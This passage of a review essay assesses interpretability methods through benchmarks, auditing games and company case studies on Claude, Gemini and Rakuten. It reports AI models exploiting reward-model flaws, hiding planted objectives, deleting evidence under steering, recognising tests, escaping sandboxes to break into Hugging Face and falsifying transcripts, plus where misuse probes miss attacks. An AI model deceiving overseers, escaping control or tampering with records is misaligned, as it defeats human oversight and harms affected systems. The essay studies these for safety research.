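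Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly defend SAEs along these lines. They matched features of the 9B model to the tags people give their questions on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. For several subjects, the steering scores came close to the published score for LoRA, although prompting remained ahead. However, Wu and colleagues had measured LoRA on the original, more awkward concepts. Prompting scored higher on the simpler tags, so LoRA might have too. Bad labels therefore seem to explain much, but not all, of the SAEs' poor performance on AxBench.

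### Have steering methods caught up?

Several methods now beat prompting on AxBench's own score. HyperSteer leads the Stanford leaderboard with an average of 0.917, compared with 0.894 for prompting, but HyperSteer's average covers only two of the four test settings. Prompting averages 0.903 on those two, so HyperSteer's lead there is about 0.014.

The two methods from May 2026 have clearer leads. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) began *Steer Like the LLM* by studying how a written instruction changes a model's activations. They found that it changes them strongly at some words and barely at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector pushes equally hard at every word. Their method, A-PSR, learns how hard to push at each word. It scored 0.871 and 1.120 on the two models, while an otherwise identical version that pushed equally at every word scored 0.783 and 1.053. On the larger model, prompting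 scored higher than the equal-push version but lower than A-PSR. Here an observation about the model led to the improvement, whereas Yogesh had worried that people may learn nothing about a model from methods that improve a metric.

*Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest scores for FLAS, which also works on concepts that were not in its training data. On those concepts, FLAS scores 1.015 on the smaller model, compared with 0.762 for prompting, and 1.113 on the larger model, compared with 1.091. But FLAS has 255 million trainable parameters for the 9B model, and nobody can interpret them the way one might hope to interpret a single direction. Its success is therefore better evidence that intervening on activations works than that researchers understand them.

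AxBench's score covers only three qualities of a response. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods on the same two models and also measured side effects on knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. Every steering method that expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting also did more damage overall. In their English tests on the smaller model, A-PSR raised the concept grade by 1.31 points and prompting raised it by 0.96. But A-PSR lowered the grade for relevance to the instruction by 0.48 points, while prompting lowered it by only 0.11.

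Steering may still suit someone who needs a concept to appear very strongly and can accept the damage, since it reaches strengths that the prompting baseline does not. Yang and colleagues also weight eleven kinds of side effect equally, though a hospital and a novelist would care about different ones. They appear to have trained FLAS on 500 concepts, while Jin, Deng and colleagues used 16,000 and found that performance kept rising with the number of concepts, so FLAS might have done better with more training.

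The more useful comparison may be between prompting alone and prompting with steering. Heyman and Vandeputte compared the two on formatting instructions, such as a request for a set number of sections, where a script can check the answer. Adding a single-layer version of their method to the prompt raised accuracy from 72.5% to 89.8% on Microsoft's Phi-3 mini and from 85.7% to 93.1% on Gemma 2 9B, but made the responses slightly less coherent. On its own, the same method did worse than prompting on both models.

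Steering is also at a disadvantage to prompting on AxBench because developers train models to follow written instructions. Prompting has less of an advantage when stating the instruction would defeat its purpose. An auditor who writes "behave as if nobody is testing you" tells the model about the test, which is one reason the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used a steering vector.

### Finding circuits and causal variables

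*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compares methods for finding the part of a network responsible for a behaviour, which prompting cannot do. The benchmark covers four tasks and five models, and has two tracks.

One track evaluates methods for finding circuits. It measures how much of the model's behaviour a method's circuits preserve at different sizes, and scores the method by the area under the resulting curve. A method scores well if even its small circuits behave like the whole model.

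The other track is about finding where a model stores an intermediate result. Suppose a model adds 27 and 15, and a researcher thinks one direction in its activations records the carried 1. She runs the model on 21 + 14, where nothing is carried, and copies the value along that direction into the first calculation. If she is right, the model's answer should change from 42 to 32.

On this track, the best method was distributed alignment search, which trains on such swaps until it finds a direction that has the predicted effect. SAE features were no better than ordinary neurons. For circuits, the best methods either estimated each component's contribution to the output or learned which components they could remove. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports further gains in a later competition from combining several circuit-finding methods and from using non-linear methods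 to find variables.

MIB is a stricter test than reconstruction error because a method has to predict what happens when somebody intervenes on the model. But its score measures success at a goal within interpretability, such as finding where a model represents the carried 1, rather than at a downstream task. Even a perfect score would not show that anyone could use the finding to fix wrong sums. A researcher can therefore use MIB to choose a localisation method, but to learn whether localisation is worth doing, she would have to apply the located component to a task such as correcting the model's arithmetic and compare the result with fine-tuning.

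### Auditing games

An auditing game, in which investigators look for an objective that researchers have hidden in a model, is closer to a real use. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues built such a game around reward models, the systems that grade a language model's answers during training. They taught a model about supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited flaws that training had never rewarded it for exploiting, which suggests that it had acquired the general objective of getting high scores from reward models.

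Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth, which could only send prompts and read the answers, did not find it. The successful teams' methods included SAEs, prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data.

The fourth team lacked both the training data and the weights, so the difference can't be credited to the model's internals alone. Marks and colleagues later tested individual techniques with the answer known and found that semantic search, which looks for documents by meaning, was a good baseline. Nanda and colleagues noticed this weakness in the game. There were also only four teams, and a fair test of internal methods would need at least one team with the weights but no data, and one with the data but no weights.

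*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) replaces the single game with 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include deferring too readily to users, opposing AI regulation and being secretly loyal to a particular country. None of the models reveals its behaviour when asked directly. An AI agent investigates the models, so the researchers can give it different tools and count how often it succeeds with each. Using human teams would be very expensive, because each tool would require 56 audits.

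Some tools that did well when tested alone failed to make the agent more successful, which the researchers call a tool-to-agent gap. Tools that use the model's internals could help, but the agent did best with tools that only send prompts and read the answers.

A tool that can reveal the right clue is still useless if the investigator never thinks to use it or doesn't recognise the clue among many false leads. SAEs seem especially prone to this problem because they can produce long lists of features with unreliable labels. A human expert might make better use of such a list than the agent did, so the ranking of tools may not hold for human auditors, or for stronger agents. Researchers should therefore test a tool together with the people or agents who will use it.

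### Known targets and unexpected findings

*Position* (2025), which argues that researchers should use SAEs to discover unknowns, offers an explanation for the poor results. In probing and steering, researchers already know the concept, such as harmful intent or baseball, so they can train a method on labelled examples of it, while an SAE learns its features without labels. SAEs should be more useful when researchers are looking for concepts they don't already know.

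The benchmarks fit the first half of this argument well. When researchers had a known target and enough labels, methods trained on those labels nearly always performed best, including distributed alignment search on MIB. The evidence for the second half comes mostly from unplanned findings.

While preparing their test, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best SAE features for separating harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting questions, without learning anything about harm. They removed this and other differences in format before comparing the methods. They point out that this made the comparison harder for SAEs, because the linear probe also benefited from the cleaner data.

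Kantamneni and colleagues made a similar discovery in a dataset of human and AI-written text. One SAE feature distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. The AI-written texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. In another dataset, of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a feature for bad grammar often disagreed with the labels, and many of the labels turned out to be wrong. A majority vote of three language models rejected 25% of them. On the disputed sentences, the feature agreed with the vote much more often than a logistic regression trained on the faulty labels did. The SAE's advantage makes sense, because an SAE trained without labels cannot learn the mistakes in them.

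The researchers then checked whether they had needed an SAE to notice these problems. They ran an ordinary probe for AI-written text over millions of words from other sources and found that it, too, responded most strongly to punctuation. A logistic regression also flagged many of the mislabelled sentences. They concluded that baselines could have produced the same insights.

That conclusion somewhat understates the value of SAEs. By the time the researchers tried the baselines, they knew what they were looking for, which made it easier to find. Smith and colleagues are not sure they would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone. The same uncertainty applies to the link between DNA fragment length and Alzheimer's disease.

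A better test would plant flaws in several datasets and give the datasets to investigators who don't know what the flaws are. Some investigators would get SAE features, others the examples that most strongly activate an ordinary probe, and others only the raw data. The auditing games come closest to this design. In those games, SAEs contributed to success but didn't clearly beat simpler tools. For now, using SAEs for exploration is reasonable when somebody has already trained them, as with the Gemma models. The case for training new ones for this purpose is weaker.

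### From artificial tasks to real ones

All of these tasks are artificial in some way, and results often change when the task changes slightly. When Yang and colleagues gave the smaller Gemma model English instructions, FLAS raised the concept grade by 1.06 points, but it raised the grade by only 0.47 with instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. A-PSR and prompting kept their full effect in those languages. If a method can lose more than half of its effect in another language, a high AxBench score is weak evidence that it will work in a product.

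A further limitation is that most of the steering and probing results come from two Gemma models released in 2024, which are much smaller and less capable than the models companies now sell. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reports that prompting stops improving on Gemma 2 9B, while steering vectors continue to benefit from larger or more capable models. If this continues, steering works better on current systems than it did in the original AxBench results. But more capable models also tend to follow instructions better, so the comparison needs to be repeated on them.

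The graders are also models. Jørgensen and Hansen found responses that matched the requested concept but received a concept grade of 0. A small trial with Danish students suggested that people would grade some responses higher, though it found no clear evidence that the model favoured one steering method over another. Grading errors matter more now that some leads on AxBench are only a few hundredths of a point.

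Hidden objectives are harder to benchmark, because planting them may make them easier to find. A model trained on a narrow subject can carry traces of that subject in its activations even when it reads unrelated text. An investigator can pick up these traces without learning how to find an objective that emerged gradually during ordinary training. AuditBench varies both how researchers plant a behaviour and how they train the model to deny it, which makes a tool less likely to succeed by exploiting one training method, but all 14 behaviours are still deliberately planted.

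Artificial tasks can also make internal methods look worse than they are. They usually come with clean labels and a target someone can state in a sentence, and prompting and supervised training do best under those conditions. A company worried about a new model may have neither. So a loss on AxBench is good evidence against using SAEs to make a model talk about baseball, but much weaker evidence about using them to search for problems nobody has identified.

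Researchers could measure how well the artificial tasks predict real success. They could rank auditing tools on AuditBench, use the same tools on new models before release, and record which tools first reveal problems that later turn out to be real. Even a few dozen such problems would give a rough idea of whether the ranking also holds for real audits.

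## Interpretability in use inside AI companies

A few companies have used interpretability methods on models they sell or were about to release. These cases are better evidence than any benchmark of whether the methods help with problems people actually have. The people responsible for keeping a model or product safe usually raised the problem.

### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic examined the internals of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in 2025. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report for the release, calls this the first such audit of a leading language model, to the company's knowledge. Ordinary behavioural tests had shown that the model wrote more and more often, as training went on, that a scenario looked like a test. Models that write this rarely go on to misbehave. The auditors could have excluded those answers from the results, but that works only if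 a model always mentions its suspicion.

The interpretability team first searched broadly by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a middle layer of the model. They compared its features early and late in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On several tests of misbehaviour, the features that grew most included those for fake or suspicious content, fiction, machine-generated text and AI safety. The features hardly changed on ordinary documents. The SAE was useful for exploration here, though the model's written remarks had already suggested the same thing.

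The team then built steering vectors, some of them from pairs of contrasting prompts. For one pair, they recorded the activation a at the last token (a word or part of a word) of each sentence and subtracted:

v = a("The following is a fictional scenario.") − a("The following is a real scenario.")

Most of what the two sentences have in common cancels out, which should leave a direction for fiction as opposed to reality. Another pair contrasted an AI undergoing testing with an AI having a conversation. While the model worked through a test, the researchers changed its activation h at every token to

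h′ = h − c·v

where c sets the strength. They did this with 14 vectors, four from pairs of prompts and ten from SAE features. The table gives the highest rate of misbehaviour that any vector produced on three tests.

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it was being tested | Misbehaviour without steering | Misbehaviour with steering | Claude Sonnet 4 without steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented dilemmas that tempt the model (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
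| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

In one of the invented dilemmas, the model plays a company's assistant that has leaked the firm's techniques to students. A compliance scan is coming, and a maintenance window would let the assistant delete the evidence without leaving a log. Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to do this. When researchers subtracted the vector for testing, it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files.

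Steering can also damage a model. The researchers chose strengths by hand to get the largest visible effect without much loss of coherence, and used a classifier to exclude garbled answers. As a control, they steered along ten random SAE features. This reduced the model's remarks about being tested less than the original steering did, and produced no misbehaviour on the 100 dilemmas. Strong steering in an arbitrary direction is therefore not enough to explain the result, but the control is weaker for the vectors made from pairs of prompts, because the team matched the random features' size only to that of the other SAE features.

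The experiment shows that the 0% on the dilemmas depended partly on the model treating them as unreal. The 8% figure does not mean that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves 8% of the time, because it comes from extreme scenarios that few users would create and from the most effective of 14 vectors. Most of the other vectors gave between 0% and 5%.

Anthropic is somewhat reassured that even the steered model did no worse than Claude Sonnet 4. On the dilemmas, the two models' results are too close to show much, since 8 cases in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 15%. The comparison is also uneven, because Sonnet 4 ran without steering and may recognise some tests too. The sabotage test is better evidence that Sonnet 4.5 had really improved, because the gap there is much larger.

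The vectors might also have removed something besides awareness of being tested. Anthropic replies that its prompts mention neither good nor bad behaviour, and that its features do not seem to represent ethics. This is a good answer for the prompts, but a weaker one for the feature for fake or suspicious content, which makes the model more likely to write words such as "fraud". A model that is less alert to fraud might go along with a bad request whether or not it suspects a test. When the researchers suppressed this feature in one simulated audit, the model trained a system on user data marked "Do Not Use". It wrote that this violated the policy, so it had not overlooked the rule.

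The researchers also tested whether the activity of four features, without steering, predicted which of 1,000 answers from an earlier version of the model were bad. It predicted them better than chance, but only weakly. Awareness of being tested therefore seems to be one influence among several.

The audit's effect is harder to establish. Anthropic released the model and judged it very likely one of the most trustworthy systems available. It called for more realistic tests and recommended that audits of internals become a standard part of safety evaluation before release. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it decided not to publish full results from one set of tests. In the system card passage that Willison quotes, the company explains that the model often wrote that it was being tested and was probably aware of it in other cases too. The Sonnet audit had investigated the same concern about unspoken awareness,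 but the written remarks alone might have been enough reason to withhold the full results.

The audit influenced other interpretability researchers. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda named it first among the case studies that led his team to change direction. In its 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, and that awareness of being tested has so far had only modest effects on behaviour. The company continues to monitor the trend.

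### Incident investigations and production monitors

By December 2026, requests of this kind had changed what Anthropic's interpretability team works on. Lindsey attributes the team's move to nearer-term research partly to a growing number of real incidents. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions that their instructions ruled out. Someone then has to find the cause and explain it to the public. Lindsey argues that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which details of the situation drove its decision. His team has worked on several such investigations, including one that arose during cybersecurity testing by the UK AI Security Institute.

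His other main reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a model can plan something harmful without writing about it, a monitor that reads only text can't detect the plan.

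Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs monitors in production based on tools that translate activations into sentences, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. One such tool, natural language autoencoders, had already helped audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that it revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not write this down, and that they checked these findings with other methods. AI agents with the tool also did better than baselines in a staged auditing game, even without the training data.

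An investigator can show that suppressing a feature changes what the model does in a reconstruction of a real incident. But nobody planted the cause, so she cannot check her explanation against a known answer as she could in a staged game.

### Watching for misuse of Gemini

Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect when someone asks Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with a cyberattack. The task is difficult because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. Another language model can judge each prompt, but if it is as capable as Gemini, monitoring may double the cost of every request. A probe uses activations that Gemini has already computed, so running it costs over 10,000 times less.

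The first problem was long prompts. A simple linear probe scores every token and takes the average, so a 100-token request for an attack inside a 900,000-token prompt contributes only one part in 9,000 to that average. The probe the researchers chose instead scores each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest score. They could also have trained an older type of probe on long prompts, but that was 22 times more expensive.

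| Kind of error | Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | Selected probe | Simple linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.05% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 14.09% | 6.71% | 11.41% |
| False alarms on very long harmless prompts | 0.7% | 1.23% | 0.5% |
| Missed short attacks | 8.58% | 8.58% | 13.69% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 6.06% | 3.03% | 99.13% |
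| Missed attacks that build up over a conversation | 13.51% | 26.25% | 63.32% |
| Missed attacks using known jailbreaks | 8.74% | 2.41% | 70.48% |
| Missed attacks that a model rewrote as stories | 20.65% | 42.46% | 47.56% |
| Weighted total | 2.04% | 2.64% | 6.18% |

The selected probe is about as accurate as Flash overall. It does better on long prompts and known jailbreaks, but much worse on attacks that develop over a conversation or are hidden in a story. Kramár and colleagues write at one point that their best probe outperforms all the language models, but in their results Flash has a lower (better) total score than any probe.

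The totals also depend on how much a missed attack counts compared with a false alarm. The paper's formula gives each missed-attack rate a weight of 5, but the published totals fit a weight of 2. With a weight of 5, the totals would be about 3.1% for Flash and 4.2% for the selected probe, a wider gap than in the published totals.

False alarms on ordinary requests get by far the largest weight, 50, because real attacks are rare. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, a million short requests would include 100 attacks. The selected probe would catch about 91 of them and raise about 7,000 false alarms, too many to justify blocking every flagged request.

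A cascade can deal with this by having the probe classify the clear cases alone and pass the uncertain ones to a language model. When Kramár and colleagues passed about 8% of prompts to Flash, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either did alone. A cascade could also beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. Most of the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

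The researchers could automate part of the work because they had a single score to improve. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to raise its score, tried about 2,500 designs and found a probe roughly as good as the selected one. When the researchers used the same system to write jailbreaks, it sometimes found prompts so long that they crashed the server. The scoring counted a missing reply as a successful attack, so the team had to change it.

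Google has since put probes that detect cyberattacks into public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed this. This is one of the clearest actionable results in the field because it changed a working product. Kramár and colleagues do not report how many attacks the probes have stopped or how many legitimate users they have interrupted. They also say the techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

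A probe that works against malicious users may not work against a model that is itself trying to evade monitoring. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) leaves this question open, particularly where developers also use the probe's score to train the model. Such training could teach the model to evade detection by the probe without improving its behavior.

### A personal-data filter at Rakuten

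The Japanese technology company Rakuten wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents before processing them further. Nobody could train the filter on real customers' data, and missing personal data was worse than a false alarm. Benchmarks seldom include these two conditions. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes how the two companies trained several kinds of probe on synthetic messages and tested them on real ones.

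The SAE probes generalized best from synthetic to real messages, and Rakuten deployed them. Smith et al. and Kantamneni et al. had found the opposite. Goodfire suggests several reasons for the difference: its probes label individual tokens, many of the messages are in Japanese, its SAE has fewer features than most, and the gap between synthetic and real messages may be unusually large. The SAE probes did not beat ordinary probes on English-only data, so the language may matter a good deal.

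The filter runs on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that reads each message alongside the main one. When the researchers simply asked this model to find the personal data, it reached an F1 score of 51%. F1 combines the share of personal data found with the share of alarms that are correct. The SAE probe reached 96% using the same model's activations. Goodfire estimates that the probe costs 10 times less than GPT-5 Mini and 500 times less than Claude Opus 4.1, which perform comparably when they read the text. (On its customer page, Goodfire gives the range as 15 to 500 times.)

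These savings do not show that Rakuten needed interpretability. The researchers also fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller text classifier than Llama. It matched the SAE probes when both had to mark the exact boundaries of each item, and beat them when marking half of an item was enough. Goodfire acknowledges that fine-tuning is the better choice in some settings. But it argues that a company already running Llama can add a probe for each new rule at almost no cost and leave the existing probes unchanged. This is plausible for a business with dozens of rules, but the study tests only one kind of filter.

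The Rakuten filter also differs from the Gemini probes in that it reads the activations of Llama, not those of the agent that replies to the customer. This is fine for finding a phone number in a message, but it would not detect the agent planning something harmful.

### Who supplies the expertise

These projects combine working with experts and setting a downstream task. Kramár and colleagues had a measurable task, and cybersecurity experts chose and labelled the short attacks and the harmless questions that resemble them. Without those labels, the researchers could not have told whether a probe was blocking criminals or students on a security course. Rakuten knew which errors it had to avoid. At Anthropic, people assessing alignment needed to know whether they could trust a test, and the interpretability team gave them a partial answer.

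The experts here were also unusually easy to work with. Most of them worked for the same company as the researchers, had an urgent problem and could act on the result. An obstetrician who joins a university project for an hour a month has none of these advantages. The cases are therefore encouraging for work with experts who are close by, but less useful for learning how to involve people from a distant profession.

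Some developers already use language models to do part of the expert's work. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, a language model labels the passages, and the researchers exclude any that remain unlabelled from both training and evaluation. This makes it easier to collect more examples. But if the language model consistently mistakes one kind of defensive work for an attack, the probe can learn the mistake and still score well. The paper lists better labels as future work and says that extending the probes to biological weapons will require suitable data, clear policies and separate evaluations.

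### Who can check the results

Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies describing their own products. Anthropic has an interest in showing that it audits its models carefully, and Goodfire sells the kind of system that Rakuten bought. Both disclosed unflattering details, such as the weak predictions from Anthropic's features and the strong fine-tuned baseline, which makes their accounts more credible. But outsiders cannot rerun the experiments on Claude or count the probes' mistakes on Gemini's users. They can test some of the methods on popular open models, for which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released trained natural language autoencoders.

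The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire in 2026 about an acquisition or partnership. The talks suggest that OpenAI's leaders expect interpretability research to be useful, but not that they have used it successfully.

An incident at OpenAI shows how little evidence outside investigators may have. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, notes that they relied on about 1,300 transcripts, the agents' written reasoning and a message board. The agents had looked into how to falsify their own transcripts, and METR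 found small successful alterations in roughly 7% of those it evaluated. The words "activation" and "interpretability" do not appear in METR's 91-page report.

Henry concludes that no one read the model, which doesn't mean that it was unreadable, though he grants that the tools for such long and complicated episodes are immature. The incident does not show that those tools would have done better than monitoring the model's written reasoning. OpenAI says that its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it wasn't running. Comparing the two approaches would require running both on the same model, but METR could not even send that model a prompt, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers didn't have access either.

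## How to specify a task so that its result means something

When a tool fails to help an auditor or a doctor, the tool may be bad, or the task may have left no room for improvement. Hullman, a computer scientist, argues that researchers can often find out which tasks leave room for improvement before they test anyone. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Hullman, Guo and Ustun, 2025) develops the method from statistical decision theory, the mathematics of choosing well under uncertainty, and values an explanation only by how much it improves decisions on a stated task. Orgad and colleagues' criteria of concreteness and validation also call for a task, but decision theory specifies more exactly what a task must contain.

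### The parts of a task

Hullman's example is an auditor who must decide whether a language model's training data included toxic comments.

| Part | Meaning | In the audit |
|---|---|---|
| State | The fact that the decision-maker doesn't know | Whether the training data included toxic comments |
| Action | The available choices | Flag the model or pass it |
| Signal | What the decision-maker sees before choosing | A prompt, the model's continuation, and descriptions of the top SAE features |
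| Scoring rule | The score for each pair of action and state | 1 for a correct decision, 0 for a wrong one |
| Information model | How often each signal occurs together with each state | The share of toxic models, and how often each signal appears for toxic and for clean ones |

Once researchers have fixed all five, they can calculate the best score that anyone could expect. They imagine an ideal reasoner who knows the information model and always chooses the action with the highest expected score. The value of information is the difference between this reasoner's score with the signal and without it:

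value of information = R(V) − R(∅)

R(V) = Σᵥ p(v) · maxₐ Σₛ p(s | v) · u(a, s)

R(∅) = maxₐ Σₛ p(s) · u(a, s)

Here v is a signal, s is a state, a is an action and u is the scoring rule. R(V) is the reasoner's average score over all signals when it picks the best action for each one, and R(∅) is its average score when it has to pick a single action for all cases. The value is never negative, because an ideal reasoner can ignore a useless signal.

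### When a good warning is worth nothing

Suppose the signal is a single warning, which appears for 80% of models trained on toxic data and 10% of clean ones. If 30% of all models were trained on toxic data, an auditor without the warning does best by passing every model, and is right 70% of the time. If she has the warning and flags every model that triggers it, she correctly flags 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 of all models and correctly passes 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so her accuracy rises to 87%.

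If only 5% of models are toxic, an auditor who passes every model has an accuracy of 0.95. Out of 1,000 models, the warning appears for 40 of the 50 toxic ones and 95 of the 950 clean ones. A model with a warning is still more likely to be clean, so the best auditor passes it and her accuracy stays at 0.95. No study with these numbers could show that the warning improves accuracy, however skilled the participants were.

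Now suppose that missing a toxic model does 10 units of harm and a false alarm does 1. Passing every model does an average of 0.05 × 10 = 0.50 units of harm per model. Flagging the models with a warning does 0.01 × 10 = 0.10 through misses and 0.095 through false alarms, or 0.195 in total. Under these assumptions, flagging a model reduces expected harm if its chance of being toxic is more than one in eleven, and a model with a warning has about a 30% chance.

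| Toxic models | Scoring rule | Best result without the warning | Best result with it | Value of the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| 5% | Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 5% | Cost, with a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm | 0.50 | 0.195 | 0.305 |

The warning is equally reliable in all three rows, so we can't say whether it helps auditors until we specify how common toxic models are and how bad each kind of error is. In a simulated audit, Hullman and colleagues randomly paired each test prompt with either a toxic or a clean model. If both were equally likely, a warning with this reliability could raise accuracy from 0.50 to 0.85. An even split makes it easier for a tool to show an effect, but the same tool might be useless to an auditor who rarely meets a toxic model.

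Hullman and colleagues also apply the calculation to people who estimate house prices. Knowing a house's age, number of bedrooms and building material lowers the ideal reasoner's average error by 24.2 percentage points. If the reasoner has already seen a person's own estimate, the same facts lower the error by only 9 points. People evidently use much of this information already, so an explanation that helps them use it can improve their estimates less. Hullman and colleagues recommend making both calculations before running a study with people.

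Researchers have to estimate the information model from data, which is hard when the signals are texts or images. Each text or image may appear only once, so a reasoner fitted to the data would memorise the answers. Hullman and colleagues therefore group similar signals and check that the result holds on other cases. But participants then have to see the grouped signals too, or they might know more than the ideal reasoner. It is not obvious how an auditor would read a group of prompts instead of a single one.

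### Can an explanation raise the ceiling?

R(V) is a ceiling on what anybody with the signal can expect to score. Hullman and colleagues prove that many explanations cannot raise it. Let x be the facts of a case, ŷ the model's prediction and z an explanation computed from the two. Anyone who has x and ŷ could work out z, so an ideal reasoner learns nothing by seeing it:

p(s | x, ŷ, z) = p(s | x, ŷ)

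The reasoner has the same beliefs as before, so it takes the same action and gets the same score. Hullman concludes in her post that the ceiling is a property of the task and that no feature attribution or visualisation can raise the score above it.

In the pregnant patient's case, the proof assumes a reasoner who already knows the true probability of preeclampsia for every possible case note. Hullman and colleagues point out that this reasoner would not need the model's prediction either, because the model computes it from the same note. The result is therefore no more an argument against explanations than against diagnostic models.

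Researchers who study probes had a similar debate a few years earlier. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proved that the activations of BERT, a language model, contain no more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence does. They suggested that the field instead study how easily the information can be extracted. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) shows that this limit does not apply to a reasoner that still has to learn from data. Processing a sentence can give such a reasoner information it did not have.

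The proof also covers only explanations computed from x and ŷ alone. In the toxic-data audit, the unknown state is a fact about the model itself. Suppose a toxic and a clean model both answer a greeting with "Have a nice day". Nothing computed from the prompt and answer can separate the two models, but their activations may differ. If the models behaved identically on every test prompt, an auditor who saw only text could do no better than 0.50 accuracy on an even split. A warning based on activations could still raise her accuracy to 0.85.

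Hullman's claim that an explanation can at best help people extract what is "already implicit in the model's inputs and outputs" is therefore too strong for audits of this kind. The proof still holds if the signal includes the model's weights, since an ideal reasoner could compute every SAE feature from them. But researchers must then include the weights when they calculate the ceiling, which may make it much higher. If researchers always run the SAE on one fixed model's activations for the prompt, its features carry no information about which of the two models wrote the answer.

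There is some evidence that models' internals contain more than their outputs show. *Inside-Out* (2025) tested three language models and found that scoring answers from their internals measured more factual knowledge than any output-based method, by a relative 40% on average. *Pando* (2026) compared tools for predicting a model's behaviour, giving those with and without access to internals the same record of questions and answers. When the models' explanations of their behaviour were faithful, prompting did at least as well as every method that used internals. Access to internals helped only when a tool isolated the features that mattered for the decision.

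Even where the proof holds, people are not ideal reasoners. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, compare an encrypted document with the readable version. In theory both contain the same information about the document's topic, but without the key only the readable version is useful. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to what an observer can compute, and under their definition computation can create information. The rules of chess, for example, determine the best move in every position, so an ideal reasoner who knew them would learn nothing from AlphaZero. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that AlphaZero itself clearly learned more than a little from those rules, although classical information theory seems to imply that it didn't.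 Similarly, the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves already knew the rules but could still learn from the moves.

Hullman and colleagues describe two kinds of people whom an explanation can help. One cannot work out the probabilities from the raw facts, and finds them easier to see in the explanation. The other knows the probabilities but chooses carelessly, and can use the explanation to judge whether to trust the model in a particular case. Someone who knows nothing about the subject cannot judge the prediction or the explanation, and needs direct information about what is being predicted, such as the chance that the prediction is correct. An obstetrician can object when the shading on a case note emphasises the wrong symptom, but a lay participant may gain nothing from the same shading. A test on lay people could therefore miss a benefit to doctors.

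Experts may also know facts that are missing from the signal, as doctors did about the asthma patients in the pneumonia records. A ceiling calculated from those records would not limit the doctors. Researchers can allow for this by first collecting the experts' judgements and adding them to the signal, as in the house-price example.

### Telling participants how they will be scored

Even a well-chosen task can produce a misleading result if researchers grade participants on something other than what they asked them to do. Suppose researchers tell auditors that 5% of models are toxic and that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Given those instructions, the best strategy is to flag every model with a warning. If the researchers then grade by accuracy, an auditor who does this scores 89.5%, because she correctly flags 4% of the models and correctly passes 85.5%. An auditor who ignores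 the warning and passes every model scores 95%. The researchers might conclude that the warning made auditors worse, even though the auditor who used it did exactly what they had asked.

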